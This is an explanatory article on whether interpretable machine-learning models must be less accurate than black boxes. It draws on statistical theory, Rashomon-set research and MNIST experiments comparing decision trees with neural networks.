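# Do Interpretable Models Have to Be Less Accurate? Evidence from Handwritten Digits and Beyond

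## The disputed claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few quantities. Others, especially large neural networks, do so much arithmetic on their input that nobody can explain in plain terms how they reached an answer. Many researchers and engineers assume that complicated models predict better, so anyone who wants a model they can understand must give up some accuracy. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued about this assumption since at least 2001. The argument matters most in fields like medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can harm someone and people want both accurate predictions and a way to check how the model made them.

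### Data, accuracy and error

A computer receives an image of a handwritten 7, on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, as 784 numbers that each record how dark one pixel is. A digit-reading model takes in those numbers and returns one of ten labels, 0 to 9. To build the model, an engineer collects many images with known labels, the *training data*, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, until its answers mostly match the labels. A model can do well on these images just by memorising them, so the engineer measures its performance on other labelled images held back from training, the *test data*. *Accuracy* is the share of test images the model labels correctly, and the *error rate* is the share it labels incorrectly. If the 7 is one of 10,000 test images, labelling it as a 1 adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

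### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations after the fact

A *black box* is a model whose computation people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives two possible reasons: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. A neural network that reads the 7 is a black box even if its owner publishes every parameter, because nobody can work out from thousands or millions of numbers why the answer was 7.

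An *interpretable model* is one whose designers have restricted its form so that a person can follow how it reaches its predictions. The right restriction depends on the field. For a table of medical records, it usually includes sparsity, meaning the model uses only a few of the available columns. Sparsity is generally not part of the restriction for photographs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels.

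A *post hoc explanation* gives some account of a black box's behaviour, using a separate method applied after training that leaves the model unchanged. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (Raj, 2025) shows one for a digit. A neural network labels an image as a 7, and a method called SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, colours the pixels red where they counted towards a 7 and blue where they counted against it. The colours show which pixels mattered, but not how the network combined them.

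Rudin distrusts such explanations on principle. She argues that an explanation that always matched the black box would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. She also shows that, for one photograph, the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Heat maps of the 7 could fail in the same way if they highlighted the long stroke as evidence for both 7 and 1. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more forgiving, arguing that an explanation after the fact may still carry useful information. People also explain their own decisions this way, since nobody can inspect the workings of a brain.

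A post hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the black box unchanged. Accuracy can change only when an interpretable model replaces the black box. The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy of a specified black box minus that of a specified interpretable model on the same test data, in percentage points. It is negative when the interpretable model is more accurate.

### MNIST and the first results on it

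The 7 could come from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits behind many of the results on both sides. Its images came from two sets issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise, so results depended on which set was used for training and which for testing. LeCun and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, mixed the two and called the result "modified NIST". They put digits by 250 of the 500 students in the new training set and digits by the other 250 in the new test set, so no student's handwriting appeared in both. Employees' digits made up the rest of each set. The training set has 60,000 images. The standard test set has 10,000, half from each source. Each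 digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, centred in the 28-by-28 image.

MNIST became a standard test for fairly plain reasons. Anyone could download it, everyone could use the same split, and the images needed no further preparation. The 1998 paper also supplied a long list of error rates for newcomers to beat. Here are some of them, all for digits left at their original slant (LeNet-1 worked on images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels):

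| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% |
| Linear classifier, one unit per pair of digits | 7.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.0% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers (300 and 100 units) | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies added to the training data | 0.8% |

The linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits. It multiplies the pixels of the 7 by each digit's weights, adds the products, and returns the digit with the largest sum. Nearest neighbour has no training step. It compares the 7 with all 60,000 training images and chooses a digit based on the labels of the most similar ones. The LeNets are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges and strokes, then combine the results.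 The best single LeNet-5 misclassified 82 test images, some of which are ambiguous to people too.

The linear classifier is about 11 points less accurate than LeNet-5 trained without the distorted copies. That is a large gap, but LeCun and colleagues included the linear classifier only as a baseline, and nobody in 1998 was trying to make it as accurate as an interpretable model could be. Straightening slanted digits beforehand cut its error from 12% to 8.4%, and nearest neighbour's from 5.0% to 2.4%, without changing the form of either model. Size is also a poor guide to how easy a model is to follow. LeNet-1 has only about 2,600 free parameters, compared with the linear classifier's 7,850, and is far more accurate, but it is harder to follow.

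### Three claims that people run together

The sentence "interpretable models are less accurate" can mean at least three things.

The *universal claim* is that, on every task, every interpretable model is less accurate than the best black box. One task on which an interpretable model matches the black box is enough to refute it.

The *task claim* is that, for a single stated task such as reading digits, the best interpretable model is less accurate than the best black box. This is hard to settle because nobody can try every interpretable model. The linear classifier's 12% error rate on MNIST shows that one interpretable model is much less accurate than the best black box, but a better one might exist that nobody has looked for. A tie wouldn't settle the claim either, since someone may yet build a better black box.

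The *average claim* is that interpretable models are less accurate on average across tasks. Whether this is true depends on which tasks are included. The average also doesn't show how much the loss varies between tasks, which matters to an engineer working on only one. A mean loss of 2 points could come from losing 2 points on every task, or from losing 20 points on one task in ten and nothing on the others.

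If the universal claim is true, so are the other two. But those two could both be true without it, because interpretable models could be less accurate on average, and much less accurate on digits, yet no less accurate on loan applications.

### Where the dispute came from

The classic statement of the assumption comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) that in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". His main example was the decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the input that ends in a prediction. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. When he presented a tree about delays in Colorado's criminal courts, Breiman heard one judge tell another that it confirmed what he already knew about a certain district. A random forest, the method Breiman favoured, combines the votes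 of 50 or 100 randomly varied trees. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Breiman supported the grades with error rates on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all of them. The gap was 1.1 percentage points on diabetes records. It was 10.9 points on handwritten ZIP-code digits, a smaller collection than MNIST, where the tree got 17.1% wrong and the forest 6.2%. A neural network handcrafted for those digits got 5.1% wrong.

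Breiman thought that choosing between accuracy and interpretability was the wrong way to frame the question, a view that people who quote him on the conflict tend to leave out. He argued that the goal is accurate information, and a simple model is only one way of getting it. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, his forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum model. The forest also identified two variables, either of which gave an error rate of 14.3% when used alone. The regression identified a different pair, and its error rate rose to 22.9% when it used only those two. On this evidence, the forest was better at identifying which variables mattered, even though it was the opaque model.

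Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, disagreed at the time, commenting that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception. Rudin (2025) retells the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and sides with Hoadley. In her reading, Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he used "simple" to mean plain linear models and trees grown by the quick methods of 1984. She counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including trees that a modern computer has optimised as a whole.

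The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which invited bids for research on explainable AI in August 2016. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, in which the highest-performing methods are often the least explainable and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The chart appeared a day later in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme manager, Gunning (2016). It plots accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate and opaque end and decision trees at the opposite end. A label on the slide reads "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha (2019) called the chart a "notional graph" when they reprinted it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial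 Intelligence Program*.

In a 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin cites the chart as an example of blind belief. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms would produce such a curve from real results, since comparing a tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair. Anyone can also manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse. DARPA itself called the chart "notional", so the objection about data applies less to the agency than to people who cite the chart as a finding.

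Rudin calls it a myth "that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Because of the word "necessarily", this sentence denies only the universal claim. It leaves the other two open and is compatible with DARPA's "often". She goes further for tables whose columns mean something on their own, where she says simple and complex models often show no significant difference. For computer vision, she grants that deep learning has "major performance gains" and argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy.

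The later papers challenge the average claim more strongly. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no scientific evidence for a general trade-off once one considers the whole process of cleaning data, reading the results and revising the model. By 2025 Rudin was distinguishing noisy problems from less noisy ones. When the same inputs can have different outcomes, she expects a large Rashomon set, meaning many models of nearly equal accuracy, including some simple ones. She says complex neural networks dominate when the input determines the label, as with a picture of a chair. Digits are mostly of this second kind, so if interpretable models were much less accurate on MNIST, that would not refute her.

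### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton found researchers using "interpretability" for several different properties. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A looser sense requires that each input, parameter and calculation make sense on its own. Another concerns the training algorithm, which can be proven to reach a unique solution for linear models but not for deep networks. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also distinguish knowing a model's general patterns from knowing the reason for one decision, such as a rejected loan application. The field has not settled on a definition since. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "ill-defined" and sorts its models by Lipton's scheme.

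A model's family does not guarantee that it is interpretable. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

What a designer has to give up depends on which of these properties someone demands. If a person must be able to follow every step in classifying the handwritten 7, a decision tree only three questions deep meets that demand. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, reports that such a tree, trained on raw pixel values, labelled about 50% of digits correctly. Part of the loss arises because three yes/no questions lead to at most eight outcomes and there are ten digits. Rudin and colleagues themselves accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy, particularly in extremely small models. The tree also fails the looser test, because nobody can tell from it why it uses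 one pixel and not its neighbour.

If "interpretable" means that each weight can be inspected, the linear classifier qualifies, with 88% accuracy. A person can print its weights for 7 as an image and see where ink counts for or against that digit, although the classifier's 7,840 multiplications are too many to follow by hand. If "interpretable" only means that a person can see why a particular image was classified as a 7, nearest neighbour qualifies, with 95% accuracy, because the training images most similar to that image can be displayed.

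Those figures are roughly 49, 11 and 4 points below LeNet-5's 99.05%. The comparisons are rough because the tree comes from a separate exercise and none of the three models is the best of its kind. Some uses require none of these properties. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some tasks need no explanation, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because long use has shown that the system can be trusted. Their examples include postal code sorting, the job for which LeCun's group had developed LeNet-1.

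## What statistical theory predicts

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how well a model fitted to a sample will predict new cases. It has a standard way to handle restrictions on a model, which Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) applied to interpretability in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They don't define interpretability, and assume only that someone has sorted the available models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones for the task and audience at hand, without using the training data. This gives a flexible class of all the available models and a restricted class of only the interpretable ones. For example, if the flexible class is every decision tree on the 784 pixels of a digit, the restricted class might be the trees at most three questions deep. If the flexible class is neural networks of any depth, the restricted class might be the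 networks with no hidden layer, which are linear classifiers.

### The best model in each class

A restricted class cannot contain a better model than the flexible class around it. The best restricted model also belongs to the flexible class, so the best flexible model is at least as accurate:

lowest error in the flexible class ≤ lowest error in the restricted class

The view that interpretability necessarily involves a tradeoff rests on this inequality. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) recently stated this view, describing a fundamental "cost" in expressivity, the range of patterns that a class of models can fit.

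The inequality is true but weak, because its two sides can be equal, and on some tasks they are. If a three-question tree generated the labels, another three-question tree can predict them perfectly and no black box can do better, so interpretable models do not always have to be less accurate. The inequality also applies only when one class contains the other. Networks with LeNet-5's layout do not include every decision tree, so it does not rank LeNet-5 against trees. Finally, it compares the best model in each class, and an engineer with a finite number of examples has no sure way to find either.

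### Error from limited data

A trained model's error on new cases has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the class of models being considered. Some of it is unavoidable with any class. For example, two people may write the same shape when one means a 4 and the other a 9. *Estimation error* is the extra error that arises because the model that does best on a limited set of training examples is usually not the best one in the class.

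As an invented example, suppose a flexible class of models has an approximation error of 2% and an estimation error of 4%, while a restricted class has 3% and 1%. The restricted class has the lower total error, 4% compared with 6%. If estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, 100 times as much data divides it by 10. The flexible class then has the lower total, 2.4% compared with 3.1%.

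| Training data | Flexible class | Restricted class |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 2% + 4% = 6% | 3% + 1% = 4% |
| 9 times as much | 2% + 1.33% = 3.33% | 3% + 0.33% = 3.33% |
| 100 times as much | 2% + 0.4% = 2.4% | 3% + 0.1% = 3.1% |

The restricted class is 2 points more accurate at the starting sample size. The two classes are equally accurate with nine times as much data, and beyond that the restricted class is less accurate. With unlimited data, the gap approaches 1 point, which is the difference in approximation error. Two researchers could therefore compare the same two classes on the same task and correctly report opposite results if they used different amounts of data.

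The square-root rule comes from a bound on estimation error. If every model's training error is within 2 points of its true error, the best model, with a true error of 3%, could have a training error of 5%. A worse model with a true error of 7% could have the same training error, and the engineer might pick it by mistake. The chosen model's true error is at most 4 points above the best model's, which is twice the largest gap between training and true error. For models with two possible labels, that gap is at most roughly the square root of *d/m*, where *m* is the number of training examples and *d* is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points into two groups in all eight ways, but they can't split any set of four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3.

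A restricted class never has a larger VC dimension than the class that contains it, so its upper bound on estimation error is at least as low. But Dziugaite and colleagues note that a particular trained model can do much better than the worst case for its class, so lowering the bound may not reduce the actual estimation error. Restricted models also have estimation error. Soft decision trees, a type of tree with graded answers, classify digits more accurately when trained on a neural network's outputs, so the form of the tree cannot account for all of their error.

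### When a restriction loses, ties or wins

A restriction improves accuracy if it lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues analyze the possible cases.

Restricting the model class is likely to reduce accuracy when the number of training examples is very large relative to the flexible class's capacity. The flexible class's estimation error is then already close to zero, so the restriction can reduce it by almost nothing, and any rise in approximation error adds to the total error. If the restricted class contains a model nearly as good as the best flexible one, the two classes are about equally accurate with this much data. For the restriction to improve accuracy, the amount of data must be moderate and the restriction must suit the task. The flexible class then overfits, picking up accidents of the training examples, and the restriction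 prevents this with little increase in approximation error.

How much data counts as "moderate" depends on the task as well as the model class. A class may have an infinite VC dimension and still behave like a small one on the data an engineer has. Its estimation error will then be low, so restricting the class will do little to improve accuracy.

When the best model in a class makes almost no errors, estimation error can fall much faster, in proportion to *d/m* instead of its square root. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, a flexible class with capacity 1,000 whose best model is nearly perfect, and a restricted class with capacity 100 whose best model is not. Ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000/100,000, or 1%, for the flexible class and the square root of 100/100,000, or about 3.2%, for the restricted class, despite its smaller capacity. MNIST looks like this case, with 60,000 training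 images and a black box that was already below 1% error in 1998. The theory therefore predicts a loss of accuracy on MNIST for any restricted class whose best model makes a noticeable number of errors, but it does not determine which interpretable classes those are.

### A formal price

Sorting models into interpretable and uninterpretable ignores differences of degree. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) observes that people read a model piece by piece, taking a weighted sum one weight at a time and a tree one question at a time. It therefore treats a model as the end of a path of simple changes, made one at a time, starting from an empty model.

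The number of steps is an obvious measure of how hard a model is to read, but it ignores the order in which the terms are read. In the paper's toy example, a model estimates a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, in standardised units. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between estimate and truth, is 0.25. A reader can reach this model in two steps, starting with either term. Starting with height gives a sensible intermediate model in which taller children are older, with an error of 1.13. Starting with weight gives one in which heavier children are younger, with an error of 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 of a model with no terms.

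Bertsimas and colleagues therefore score a path by adding up the errors of the models along it. If *c*(*m*ₖ) is the error of the model after step *k*, the *interpretability loss* of a path with *K* steps is

γ*c*(*m*₁) + γ²*c*(*m*₂) + … + γᴷ*c*(*m*ᴷ)

and the loss of a model is the lowest score of any path that leads to it. The number γ sets what the user cares about. A very large γ favours models with few steps, which is ordinary sparsity. A γ near zero favours paths whose earliest steps are already accurate. The *price of interpretability* is then a curve. For each limit on interpretability loss, it shows the lowest error of any model within that limit.

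They computed this curve for average test scores at Californian schools in 1998–99. The starting model used only the share of pupils who qualified for subsidised lunches, and its error was 0.122. As the scores have a variance of 1, this means the model left 12.2% of the variation unexplained. They chose a point on the curve four steps away:

| Step | Change to the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Subsidised lunches only, weight −0.87 | 0.122 |
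| 1 | Add district income, weight 0.23 | 0.122 |
| 2 | Change the lunch weight to −0.59 | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add share of English learners, weight −0.18 | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil, weight 0.07 | 0.097 |

The best possible linear model has an error of 0.095, so stopping after four readable steps adds only 0.002 to the error. This increase is very small, but the comparison covers only linear models, and a black box might do better than 0.095. Both errors are also measured on the same data used to set the weights. On that data, restricting the model can never lower the error, because the measurement includes the resulting loss of fit but not any reduction in estimation error.

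### Many good models

Theory can also suggest when a good interpretable model is likely to exist, before anyone has found it. The central idea is the *Rashomon set*, which Rudin expects to be large on noisy problems. The name comes from Breiman, who called the existence of many equally good models the "Rashomon effect", after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models, a training set and a margin θ, the set is

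all models *f* in the class with training error(*f*) ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within 1 percentage point of the best. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) uses the same set to define when a trade-off occurs. Requiring an interpretable model lowers accuracy by more than θ only if the set contains no interpretable model.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They measure size by the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all models in the class that belong to the set. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and the simple models are a random selection from the class. The chance that none of 526 simple models is good is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple models to bring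 the chance down to about the same level. Once the simple class contains one good model, searching it alone is nearly as good as searching the whole class, and the engineer has fewer chances to be misled by the training data.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random selection, and the calculation also requires the share of models that are good on new data, which nobody can observe. Another theorem in the 2019 paper avoids both problems but assumes instead that a small change in a model produces only a small change in its error, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If both assumptions hold, a large and varied Rashomon set contains many simple models. This conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming what the theorem is meant to establish.

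The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. The same researchers ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public data sets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven. Wherever the ratio was large, all five methods, including the simple ones, performed within about 5 points of one another. The methods sometimes performed similarly when the ratio was small, too.

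However, a "large" ratio here was about 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, we would have to draw more than 10³⁹ simple models at random to be reasonably sure of including a good one. So random selection cannot explain why the simple methods did well on these data sets. Simple models must be much more likely to be good than typical deep trees, most of which are nonsense, and the theory does not explain why.

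The experiments suggest a quick test. An engineer can run several standard methods, and if they all do about equally well, it is probably worth looking for an interpretable model. Handwritten digits fail this test, given the 11-point gap between the 1998 linear classifier and LeNet-5. But one of the 38 data sets contained only MNIST zeros and ones, and there the shallowest trees did about as well as deeper ones. Telling a round shape from a vertical stroke takes very few pixels, so the difficulty comes from the other digits rather than from images in general.

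### Why noisy labels favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that large Rashomon sets are so common in data about people because of label noise. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison, for example, depends partly on events that no record contains. They cite estimates of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real data sets.

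The first of the four steps in their argument is that random label noise increases the variance of a model's errors. The simplest version of the argument assumes two possible labels and a fixed probability ρ that any label is flipped. A model with true error *e* then appears to have error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*. If 20% of labels are flipped, a model that is wrong 2% of the time appears to be wrong 21.2% of the time, and the variance of its errors rises from about 0.02 to 0.17.

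Next, higher variance makes training error a less reliable estimate of true error. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it nearly triples, and an engineer would need more than eight times the data to bring it back down. The engineer then notices the problem by testing on held-back data and switches to a simpler class. In their experiments with decision trees on four data sets, the best depth fell as they added noise. Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. They prove this for trees under two assumptions about the data and confirm it by calculation on 19 data sets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later summary of this work, stresses that the argument holds even when a complicated process generated the data.

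Random label flips do not change which model is best, because the formula preserves the models' ranking. With unlimited data, a flexible class would still win. But noise increases estimation error, so the flexible class needs more data to pull ahead. If the test labels are also noisy, the measured gap between models shrinks. Models with true errors of 2% and 5% appear to have errors of 21.2% and 23%, so a gap of 3 points looks like 1.8.

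Semenova and colleagues conclude that the supposed accuracy advantage of black boxes in noisy, high-stakes fields is a "false premise". This goes further than their proofs, since they acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. A model that is "simpler" in their argument also may not be interpretable. For another method that adds together many small trees, noise reduced the number of trees that worked best, but a person may not be able to follow 100 trees any better than 500.

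### Which assumptions digits fail

Digits meet few of the conditions behind these arguments.

| Assumption | Handwritten digits in MNIST |
|---|---|
| Many labels are random errors | No. The best single LeNet-5 disagreed with only 82 of 10,000 test labels, so random mistakes can hardly exceed 1% |
| There are two possible labels | No, there are ten, although a pair such as 0 and 1 meets the condition |
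| Every good complex model has a simple one close to it | Not if "simple" means a three-question tree, which cannot return all ten digits. The linear classifier of 1998 is not close to LeNet-5 either: going by their error rates, the two disagree on at least 11% of test images |
| Seven-question trees can stand in for richer models | Doubtful, since the 2019 paper itself warns that they may not suit images |
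| Examples are independent of one another | Only roughly, because each writer contributed many digits |

The low noise limits how much good models can differ. The 2023 paper defines *pattern diversity* as the average share of examples on which two models in the Rashomon set disagree, counting models that make identical predictions once. For two labels, it is at most 2*a*(1 − *a*) + 2θ, where *a* is the lowest training error plus θ. If θ is 1 percentage point and the lowest training error is 20%, models in the set could disagree on up to 35% of examples on average. If the lowest error is 1%, the limit is about 6%. Good models of clean data therefore have to make nearly the same predictions, which leaves less variety to search for a simple one.

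An accurate interpretable digit reader may still be possible. A small tree can tell zeros from ones, even though those images are also nearly free of noise. But the theory gives no reason to expect such a model in advance, so an engineer has to build one and test it.

### Finding a simple model can be hard

A good interpretable model may exist but take too long to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules that have three alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and". For example, a lender might approve an applicant who has a job and no debts, or owns a house and has savings, or has a guarantor. Even when a perfect rule of this form exists, no method can reliably find an accurate one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of columns, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

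The task becomes easy once the rule no longer has to be readable. "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true in the same cases as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". Similarly, any rule with three alternatives is equivalent to a long list of three-part "or" conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes/no columns, there are 40 basic conditions, since each column can be yes or no, and 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 possible triples. A program starts with all of them and deletes every triple that is false for some approved applicant. It finishes quickly, though it may need more examples, and the remaining list can be far too long to read. Since the readable rule is just as accurate as the long list, an engineer who ends up with a less accurate readable rule has lost that accuracy because the search failed to find a better one, not because the model had to be readable.

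The same difficulty affects other common types of interpretable model. The 2019 Rashomon paper notes that finding the best sparse tree, rule list or whole-number scoring system can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that GOSDT, a program that searches for optimal sparse trees, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method but took up to 100 times as long. Bertsimas and colleagues could solve their path problem exactly for about ten columns and ten steps. On a small data set about job prestige, a shortcut that improves a path bit by bit found the optimal answer in 0.019 seconds, while the exact method took 5 seconds. Hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular data set may be much easier.

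A black box can even help with the search. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies *distillation*, which here means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. Suppose a trained neural network computes a small decision tree, and each step of that tree is a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Boix-Adserà proves that, for evenly distributed yes/no inputs, a program can then extract the tree in polynomial time. The best known guarantee for learning such a tree directly from examples is slower, and the resulting tree may be much larger than necessary. However, many networks do not compute anything equivalent to a small tree, so the method cannot extract one from them.

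### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

No theorem can give a single figure for the accuracy lost on all tasks. The loss is zero when a small tree generated the labels. But suppose there are 20 independent yes/no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the label is whether the number of yeses is odd. A tree that checks fewer than 20 inputs before answering is right exactly half the time, because any unchecked input can reverse the answer. A model that counts the yeses and checks whether the total is odd is always right, and it is also easy to understand. The 50-point loss therefore comes from requiring a short tree, not from requiring an interpretable model.

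Recent theorems bound narrower quantities. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the smallest error that any explanation below a set complexity must make, measured against a given black box's predictions rather than the true labels, and proves a lower bound on it. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of cases can disagree on up to 10% of them if their errors fall on different cases. A simple model can therefore imitate a black box poorly and still be just as accurate.

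*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) considers a compromise in which a tree classifies the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a black box. The tree also determines which cases to pass on, so a person can follow that step even when the final prediction is opaque. Passing on more cases makes the combined model more accurate and less interpretable. The paper's theorem includes a problem-dependent bound that is much tighter when some tree could achieve a small error without passing on any cases.

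## Decision trees and rules compared with neural networks on digits

Theory does not predict how much accuracy readable models lose on digits, so researchers have built such models and tested them against neural networks. Nearly all the readable models in this section work directly from pixels, and they belong to different model families from the networks. Each comparison measures the accuracy gap between two particular models, but it cannot show that interpretability caused the gap because the models differ in many other ways.

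### Why one pixel tells a model so little

In a table of medical records, a column such as blood pressure means much the same thing for every patient, but what a pixel indicates depends on how the digit was written. The pixel at the centre of the grid is dark in most 1s and light in most 0s, but it may be either in a 7, depending on how far the writer slants the downstroke. A 7 is defined by a relation among many pixels, which form a horizontal stroke joined at its right-hand end to a descending one. A decision tree that tests one pixel at a time needs a great many branches to cover that relation for each slant, width and position. Each test also divides the training images into smaller groups, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few examples.

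In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained ordinary decision trees on MNIST, limiting the number of questions before a prediction. They also trained trees by distillation, replacing the labels with the scores that a convolutional network gave to each of the ten digits. The network's accuracy was 99.25%.

| Maximum depth | Most leaves possible | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree |
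|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 68.49% | 71.19% |
| 8 | 256 | 80.07% | 81.25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 84.50% | 86.55% |
| No limit | No limit | 87.4% | 88.28% |

The third column gives the better result from two standard ways of choosing the questions, except in the last row, which has only one. Liu and colleagues stopped at depth ten because they considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to comprehend. A tree of that depth can contain 1,023 questions, although any one prediction uses at most ten. Without distillation, the depth-ten tree has an accuracy gap of almost 15 points.

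Removing the size limit helps little. An unlimited tree normally keeps splitting until every leaf contains images of a single digit, so it fits its training images almost perfectly, yet this one still got 12.6% of the test images wrong. A tree of unlimited size could in principle represent any way of labelling the images, so its problem is estimation error.

### Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree

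The best-known attempt to do better came from two researchers at Google Brain. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, kept the branching form but let every question use the whole image. Each branching point, or node, has a *filter*, a set of 784 weights with one for each pixel. The node computes the weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

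*p* = σ(β(**x** · **w** + *b*))

Here **x** is the image and **w** is the filter. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If the first node sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next sends it left with probability 0.8, the image reaches the leaf below with probability 0.72. After training, each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, the same for every image. The tree's prediction comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach.

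A tree of depth eight has 255 filters and 256 leaves, but explaining one prediction requires only the eight filters along its path, each of which can be viewed as a picture. In a smaller tree that Frosst and Hinton illustrate, one of the lower nodes only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would close up to form an 8. Averaging the predictions of all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but each explanation would then have involved every filter in the tree, so they chose not to do it.

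Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σₗ *P*ₗ Σₖ *T*ₖ log *Q*ₗₖ

*P*ₗ is the probability that the image reaches leaf *l*, *Q*ₗₖ is the probability that the leaf gives to digit *k*, and *T*ₖ is the target probability for that digit. (The formula printed in the paper takes another logarithm of the whole sum, which must be a slip because the sum is never positive. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.) Suppose an image of a 7 has a 0.9 probability of reaching a leaf that gives 7 a probability of 0.8, and a 0.1 probability of reaching one that gives 7 a probability of 0.1. The loss is about 0.43. Training can lower it by sending more of the 7s to the first leaf or by raising that leaf's 0.8. An added penalty favors nodes that use both branches about equally, especially near the top of the tree. Without it, some nodes sent almost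 every image the same way and stopped improving.

With ordinary labels, *T* is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. For distillation, Frosst and Hinton combined the labels with the probabilities predicted by a convolutional network. A 7 that looks rather like a 1 might then have a target of 0.9 for 7 and 0.09 for 1, which carries more information than the bare label. They reported these results for trees of depth eight:

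| Model | Test accuracy | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree trained on labels | 94.45% | 555 |
| Soft tree after distillation | 96.76% | 324 |
| Convolutional network | 99.21% | 79 |

The first tree made 476 more errors than the network. Distillation removed 231 of them, or about half.

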